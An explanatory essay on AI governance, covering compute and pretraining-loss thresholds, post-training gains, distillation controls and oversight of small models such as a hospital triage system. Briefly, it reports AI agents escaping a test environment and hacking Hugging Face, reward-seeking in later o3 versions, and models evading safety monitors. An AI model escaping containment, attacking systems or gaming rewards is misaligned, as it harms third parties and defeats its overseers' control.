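To compare post-training with scale, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, a measure that Davidson and colleagues proposed in 2023:

compute-equivalent gain = C* / C,

where C is the pretraining compute of the improved model, and C* is the pretraining compute that a model without the improvement would need to get the same score. If an improved model trained with 10²⁴ operations scores as well as an ordinary model trained with 10²⁵, the gain is 10.

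Heim and Koessler cite estimates, including Davidson and colleagues', that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations would match one trained with 10²⁶ that lacked those improvements. It would fall below the EU's systemic-risk threshold while performing like a model at California's threshold.

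The effect of post-training on a compute threshold depends heavily on the test used to measure it. The 1.3- and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger one took about 135 times as much compute. People preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, so post-training improved preference by the equivalent of more than a 135-fold increase in training compute. On reading comprehension, the small model did worse and the compute-equivalent gain was much smaller. Win rates can therefore greatly exaggerate how far post-training undermines a threshold.

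Epoch AI's main example is harder to dismiss because it uses objective tests of difficult reasoning. It compares GPT-4o with o1-high, OpenAI's o1 reasoning model on its high setting. o1's extra training probably took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest problems in the MATH collection. Epoch AI estimates that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

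OpenAI hasn't confirmed that o1 was built from GPT-4o, and o1 also uses much more computation on each answer, so training can't explain all of the improvement. Even so, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports a similar result for reasoning models in general, with a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 on three science and mathematics tests.

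A compute threshold can still be useful after a gain of 10 if most developers can get that gain. Suppose one company pretrains a model with 10²⁴ operations, another uses 10²⁵, and both add the same reasoning training. The second model will probably still be more capable, so the regulator can still use compute to identify the model that most needs examining. But both models are now more capable than the regulator expected when it chose the threshold. This is a reason to lower the threshold, but the case for using compute as a filter remains largely intact.

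Training compute works less well as a filter when developers differ in how well they post-train their models, or when important computation goes uncounted. A distilled model benefits from the compute used to train its teacher, but rules usually count only the student's own training. Epoch AI points out that training a reward model can also take a lot of compute that current rules ignore. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but the 2023 federal order did not. Microsoft's Phi-4 was trained on an unusually large amount of synthetic data, and generating it accounted for about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget.

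### Whether the missed abilities matter

Defenders of thresholds can reply that most wins by small models are irrelevant to the risks in question. Tuning a small model to mark grammar better than GPT-5.4 doesn't make it better at planning a cyberattack. Thresholds are meant to find models with broad ability, because those have the most possible misuses and the most users. In *LoRA Land*, tuned small models beat GPT-4 on most narrow tasks, but GPT-4 was far ahead on programming and on a broad exam.

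This reply works for grammar annotation and complaint sorting, but a narrow ability can also be dangerous. A small model that designs harmful proteins would not need to know any law or history. The 2023 federal order addressed this by setting a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose serious risks, and they think other rules, such as those based on use, should help cover them.

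The reply also fails for reasoning training, because that improves performance in several fields at once. A model that becomes much better at graduate-level science and competition mathematics has gained the general ability that thresholds are supposed to track. Post-training large models to reason therefore provides the strongest case against a fixed threshold, and small models tuned for one job add little to it.

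Software around the model can add further abilities without any training. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which lets Anthropic's Claude models use programming tools. A threshold based on training compute can't account for such gains, no matter which stages of training it includes.

### MIRI's proposed treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed an international agreement with much lower limits:

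- Developers must declare any training run above 10²² operations and get approval for it.
- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody may carry out post-training above 10²³ operations.

A single A100 at full speed would reach 10²² operations in about a year. Training an 8-billion-parameter model would reach that total after about 208 billion tokens, so most newly pretrained models of that size would need approval. The separate limit on post-training would allow nearly all ordinary fine-tuning, since InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about a nineteenth of the permitted compute. But R1-Zero's used more than six times the permitted compute, so the treaty would have banned it even though it falls below the EU's one-third line. A fixed limit on post-training can therefore cover a large improvement that a proportional rule does not.

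Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow in MIRI's governance programme, examined whether developers could get around limits on training compute by using more inference, the computation a model performs when it answers. The analysis compares published test scores for models trained with different amounts of compute.

On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed about 1.6 million tokens to reach a score of 70 per cent, while models trained with 10²⁵ needed about 111,000. Models trained with a tenth of the compute therefore needed about 14 times as many tokens. Ruiloba Portilla gives the increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but a factor of 14 is closer to 1.2 orders. The computation used to generate those tokens probably rose by a smaller factor, because models trained with less compute are usually smaller and need fewer operations per token.

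More tokens eventually stopped helping, and models trained with more compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b make a cleaner comparison because they came out on the same day. The larger one, which took nine times as much compute to train, scored higher on every test at every number of tokens. It also gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on τ²-Bench, the simulated customer service test. So users of a small model can make up some of the difference in training by letting it think for longer, mostly on easier tasks.

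A second way around the limits worried Ruiloba Portilla more. A developer could have a model reason at length to produce excellent answers, then train another model of similar size to give those answers directly. Repeating this could keep improving models without a larger pretraining run. Two trends make this more practical. Models are getting smaller relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, by a factor of about 0.58 a year. The cost of running a standard set of benchmarks has also been falling about 73-fold a year, though estimates vary widely. These trends don't show that any developer has made the method work. Ruiloba Portilla also cites research suggesting that models below a certain size can't learn rare and complex tasks, however much data they are trained on, which would limit how far developers could shrink them.

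### Frontier models below 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic released figures that make California's threshold look too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who announced the same figure, led the 2020 paper on scaling laws that helped make compute the standard measure.

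According to a clarification by McCandlish, relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure already includes post-training, so post-training can't push these models over the threshold. A commenter there pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish also argued that relying on a 10²⁶ threshold had left a serious incident outside the rules. OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the incident below SB 53's "reporting threshold". The reason may have been the kind of incident rather than compute, because the law requires developers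 to report only certain kinds, several of which involve death or injury. The case is therefore better evidence that the law is narrow than that its compute threshold is wrong.

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers since June 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would burden smaller companies and help the richest laboratories. He argues that leading models take about 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In October, he had already criticised a draft federal bill with the same threshold, saying that Anthropic had written it and that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

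Anthropic's figures weaken the first part of this objection. If some frontier models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, they used less than ten times the 10²⁵ threshold. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. Sacks's point about the future is stronger, because more companies will be able to afford 10²⁵ operations as chips get cheaper. Heim and Koessler likewise warn that a fixed threshold could become a growing burden on smaller developers. But better algorithms get more out of each operation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Regulators can partly resolve this conflict by also setting a minimum revenue, as California does for its strictest duties.

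The disclosure creates a bigger problem for international agreements. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 10,000 A100s running at full speed for a year, and a run of 10²⁵ takes about 1,000. Inspectors who watch only the largest data centres could miss the smaller run. backslashN's post raises this worry about plans to publish better training methods that assume every cluster able to use those methods will be monitored.

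### Limits on pretraining loss

Developers have also proposed measuring what training achieves instead of how much computation it uses. The leading candidate is pretraining loss, which is the average of

−log p(next token)

over a text the model hasn't seen, where p is the probability the base model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. With natural logarithms, a model that gives every correct token a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives each 40 per cent has a loss of 0.92. Perplexity, another common measure, is e raised to the power of the loss, so these two models have perplexities of 2 and 2.5.

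Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss accounts for better pretraining methods. If a developer reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the limit still corresponds to the same ability to predict text.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed loss as a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He published OpenAI's own figures and suggested that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

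The figures cover 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, tested on text from the company's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training. The sample of text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

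Kaplan replied in December that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind this objection. These figures combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
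| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The nearly equal losses are unsurprising if o1 and o3 started from GPT-4o's base model or a similar one, because loss measures only the base model. That supports Kaplan's point that a given loss shows roughly the least a model can do and doesn't limit how much reinforcement learning can add. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

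A limit on loss could also change what developers do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's concern that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning and use the waiting time to find better training methods. More reinforcement learning could increase the reward-seeking that appeared in later versions of o3 and so make safety researchers' work harder, even though the limit is meant to give them time.

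Comparing companies is also difficult because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies' models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 1.2 per word. If one company uses 1.2 tokens per word and the other uses 1.6, the models' losses per token will be 1.0 and 0.75. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, provided both companies used the same text.

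Deliberate cheating would be harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine an otherwise excellent model that never writes the letter Z. It gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite and it would comply with any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one or disagree about whether an unusual training method counts as cheating. Companies could also accumulate better methods while the limit was in force, then advance very quickly once it was lifted.

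Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because even an incomplete limit would slow development and could be made stricter later. They also want other limits, because they think post-training may already be enough to turn existing base models into superhuman AI researchers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of compute that companies use for research on making models more capable. Such a cap could cover reinforcement learning experiments, which a loss limit leaves out.

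Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than the phrase "speed limit" suggests. Pachocki acknowledged that loss doesn't account for advances outside pretraining, and always intended to combine it with other measurements. Kaplan supports publishing loss figures but would base limits on three other things: the ability of the finished model, whether it can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would detect gains from post-training that compute and loss can miss. However, the first two can only be tested on a trained model, so they can't replace an early filter based on compute. Kaplan also wants independent auditors to work inside the laboratories, because outsiders can't access the most advanced models while companies use them only internally.

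## How small, specialised models can be overseen

Compute thresholds, loss limits and auditors inside laboratories are meant for the most advanced models. In a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend using compute thresholds to identify the top 10 to 20 models. A 4-billion-parameter model that a hospital tunes to sort patients by urgency will never come near that list, though its mistakes could kill someone. Regulators can still oversee such a model through its use, the testing of its base model, access to the teacher model it learned from, and special rules for dangerous subjects.

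### What makes small models hard to oversee, and what helps

Small, specialised models are hard to inspect individually because there are so many of them. A single study, *LoRA Land*, produced 310 tuned models, and an inspector who spent a working day on each would need more than a year. Tuning one can take about an hour on a single chip. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can tune it and run it on a private machine, where neither the original developer nor a regulator can see it.

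The original developer's safety tests may not apply to a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites several studies that examine this problem. A hospital might choose a base model for its good safety report and then fine-tune it, but the report covers only the model as it was before tuning.

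A narrow purpose makes testing much easier. If a hospital's model reads a nurse's note and returns one of three answers (emergency, urgent or can wait), the hospital can test it on old notes for which doctors already know the right answer. Nobody can test a general assistant this way, because nobody can list everything its users will ask.

*Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (Cersosimo, 2026) recommends that ordinary institutions define a limited use, build a test for it, and deploy the model only where it has proved good enough. The study compared nine open-weight models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters on 16 kinds of multiple-choice question, including whether something was urgent. Fine-tuning on modest hardware raised the best model's accuracy by almost 27 points on 108 held-out questions. But only 50 of the original 1,085 questions were about urgency, and a tenth of each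 kind went into the final test, so it included only about five urgency questions.

Five questions are far too few for a hospital. If a model misses a share p of emergencies, the chance that it gets n of them right in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score.

| Emergencies tested, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
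|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If 20 emergencies arrive each day, a model that misses 1 per cent of them will miss about one patient every five days. The hospital would therefore want a test with closer to 3,000 emergencies, which it could draw from about five months of records. The test should also include some questions unrelated to triage, since narrow training can cause bad behaviour on other tasks (emergent misalignment).

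### Rules on use

The EU's AI Act applies its "high-risk" duties to particular uses of AI, whatever the size of the model. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, education, policing and the triage of emergency patients. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the training data, keep records, arrange human oversight and show that the system is accurate enough. A hospital that develops and uses its own model counts as the provider.

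These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards that providers need were late. They will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The triage model could fall into both categories, so the hospital would be wise to plan for the earlier date.

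According to *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, a system lawfully in use before the deadline can continue without new obligations until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital that started using its model in November 2027 could therefore avoid the obligations for years by not changing the design significantly. That is a poor incentive, because a triage model needs updating as illnesses and treatments change.

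The European Union's medical-device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), already covers software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The software's risk class depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Triage software would probably be in one of the higher classes, since a missed emergency can be fatal. An independent body would have to assess it before a company could sell it.

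A hospital that makes a device only for its own patients can avoid that outside assessment. It has to meet the general safety requirements, document the device, review how it performs, and explain why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. It also can't pass the device on to another institution.

A hospital could comply with both laws while using its own triage model that no outsider had examined, even when lives are at stake. A company selling the same model would need an independent assessment. The AI Act's product route covers only devices that need an outside assessment, so it may not cover a device made in-house. Annex III would still cover the triage model, but for most uses on that list the provider checks its own compliance.

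The division between the two laws may change again. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in December, would simplify medical-device rules and amend the AI Act's list of product laws. The July regulation moved machinery to the part of that list where sector rules largely replace the AI Act's duties, but left medical devices in the part where those duties apply directly.

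Rules on use work best on organisations that want to obey the law but might be careless. They give a hospital a reason to run the large test and keep a nurse in charge of the final decision. They also give regulators a partial list of small models. If a provider decides that a system covered by Annex III is not high-risk because it does only a narrow clerical task, the provider must still record the reasons and register the system. The Commission had proposed dropping that registration, but the Parliament and the member states kept it.

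These rules miss anyone who doesn't declare what they are doing. A doctor could run a tuned model on a laptop without telling the hospital, and someone planning an attack will not register their system.

### Tests of deliberately fine-tuned models

The developer of an open-weight model can find out, on behalf of everyone who will later tune it, how dangerous the model can become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers usually report how often the released version refuses dangerous requests. That figure is weak evidence of how the model will behave after other people have deliberately changed it.

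Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned versions of the 120-billion-parameter model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested them. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that these versions did not reach OpenAI's "High" level of risk in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

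The fine-tuned versions scored below OpenAI's o3 overall, and o3 was below the "High" level. In outside biology tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, the fine-tuned versions scored about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1. They still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On most of OpenAI's own biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models, but would not advance them much.

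These tests are much better evidence than a refusal rate, but they assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, so they probably overestimate what most people could do. They also compared fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss with rival open models that had not been fine-tuned in the same way. That understates the rivals' worst case and makes the gap between them and gpt-oss look larger than it was.

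But OpenAI ran most of the tests itself, and its own advisory group reviewed the results. The tests covered only two kinds of danger. Training methods also improve, and a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a result from 2025 gradually becomes less reassuring.

Another weakness of comparing each release with existing open models is that small increases can add up. If developers accept any release that scores no more than 3 points above the best open model, ten releases could raise the best open model's score by 30 points. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's "High" level, avoids this problem if developers keep to it.

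California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have left responsibility for most fine-tuned models with the original developer. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the bill treated a fine-tuned model as a derivative of the original unless the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than any hospital would use. The EU's one-third rule has a similar effect.

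Neither approach would have secured a worst-case test of the hospital's base model. If that model trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took

6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²³ operations.

This is enough training compute for the EU's basic documentation duties to apply, but only about 1/28 of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk and requires risk evaluations. The developer could run the test voluntarily, as OpenAI did, but the hospital would learn only whether the model could help someone make a weapon, not whether it recognises a heart attack in a patient who complains of jaw pain.

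### Access to teacher models

If the hospital doesn't have enough reliably labelled notes, it could have a frontier model label 20,000 old ones and train its small model on the answers, as long as the provider's terms allow this. The owner of a closed model can see such requests and refuse them, so access to teacher models is another point of control.

The US government has concentrated on much larger operations. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They also argued that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for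 training costs excluded the cost of data obtained through distillation.

According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies called distillation a legitimate technique but objected to misusing accounts, using proxies to hide where requests came from, and trying to get around providers' controls. They wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

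People also disagree about how much distillation achieves. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that distilled models' abilities might not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' outputs.

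American companies have since tightened their defences against distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic stopped users from editing the conversation history, which makes its models' reasoning harder to extract. As of mid-October, the US government had not put any company on its trade blacklist over distillation.

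In late November, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that these defences and new limits on overseas data centres were delaying Chinese releases, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5. The two causes are hard to separate, but computing seems to matter a great deal. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

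The safety argument for these controls is that a student can gain its teacher's abilities without the teacher's safeguards. But the controls are poorly suited to small specialists, because a narrow task needs so little data. Just Security reports that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges to over 24,000 fraudulent accounts run by three Chinese laboratories. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which could look like ordinary use by a busy customer, so the company had to find connections between accounts. Preply built its grammar model from about 190,000 examples, 1.2 per cent of the 16 million, and the hospital's 20,000 would be about a tenth of 1 per cent. A small developer can also use an open-weight teacher, and nobody can block that use.

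The agencies suggested that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. This could harm the hospital because, as The Next Web points out, some ordinary customers would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

Many innocent customers could get altered answers. For example, a provider might have a million customers, 1,000 of whom are distilling its model illicitly. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everyone else would flag 900 distillers and about 5,000 innocent customers, so roughly 85 per cent of those who get altered answers would be innocent.

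A hospital that sends 20,000 similar requests in a week looks a lot like a distiller. If the provider altered its answers, the errors would become training labels for a model that decides which patients wait. The hospital could catch the errors by testing the finished model on notes its own doctors had labelled, but it might miss them if the teacher model had labelled the test notes too. Openly refusing suspicious requests would be safer, although it would tell real distillers that the provider had noticed them.

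### Triggers for dangerous subjects

Some small models are dangerous because of their subject, so the 2023 US order, since revoked, set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for biological-sequence models. A 4-billion-parameter model would reach it after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens. Smaller projects would have fallen below the threshold. A general language model later tuned on a modest amount of biological data might also have been exempt, because most of its training would have been on ordinary text. The order also required developers only to report, not to get permission.

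A later proposal, MIRI's draft treaty, would require approval for any training run above 10²² operations, so it would cover many biological models without singling them out. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a check when DNA is ordered, by requiring federally funded research institutions to use suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen orders and verify their customers. This helps with overseeing small models because it applies however the customer designed the sequence. It doesn't address dangers that don't involve ordering DNA, and its effectiveness depends on how well the suppliers screen.

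Current federal checks before release are aimed at the most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a voluntary framework, called for by a June 2026 executive order, that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. Neither the framework nor the export controls affect a small biological model or a hospital's triage model.

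The triage model wouldn't meet a biological trigger either, since it learns from nurses' notes, not genetic sequences. For the hospital, medical-device law serves as a subject-specific trigger. Whether it applies depends on what the software is for, not on any measure of how the model was trained.

### Whether small models should need a licence

A government could go further and require a licence for every tuned model. One objection is that this would burden ordinary users for little gain in safety. If 50,000 organisations in a country each tuned a small model every year, and each application took $2,000 of staff time, the total would be $100 million a year, much of it spent on models that sort complaints or mark grammar. Someone who wanted a dangerous model could tune one on a private machine in an hour without applying.

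Supporters of oversight can reply that rules can cover how models are used, without requiring licences for the models themselves. Under such rules, almost no requirements apply to the furniture shop's complaint sorter, while many apply to the hospital's triage model. The EU has also tried to reduce the cost for small organisations. Its July regulation lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simpler quality management system, which was previously open only to the very smallest.

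This addresses the complaint about cost better than the complaint about safety, since a malicious user can ignore rules on use as easily as a licensing requirement. Tests before an open-weight release and checks by DNA suppliers are more useful against such users because they don't depend on honesty. A licence might still make sense for a few subjects, such as the design of dangerous proteins, where fewer developers would have to apply and a single failure could do enormous harm.

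A licence for the hospital's model would add little, because the risk depends on where the hospital uses it. The same model that is harmless in a study of last year's notes is dangerous in an emergency department where nobody checks its answers.
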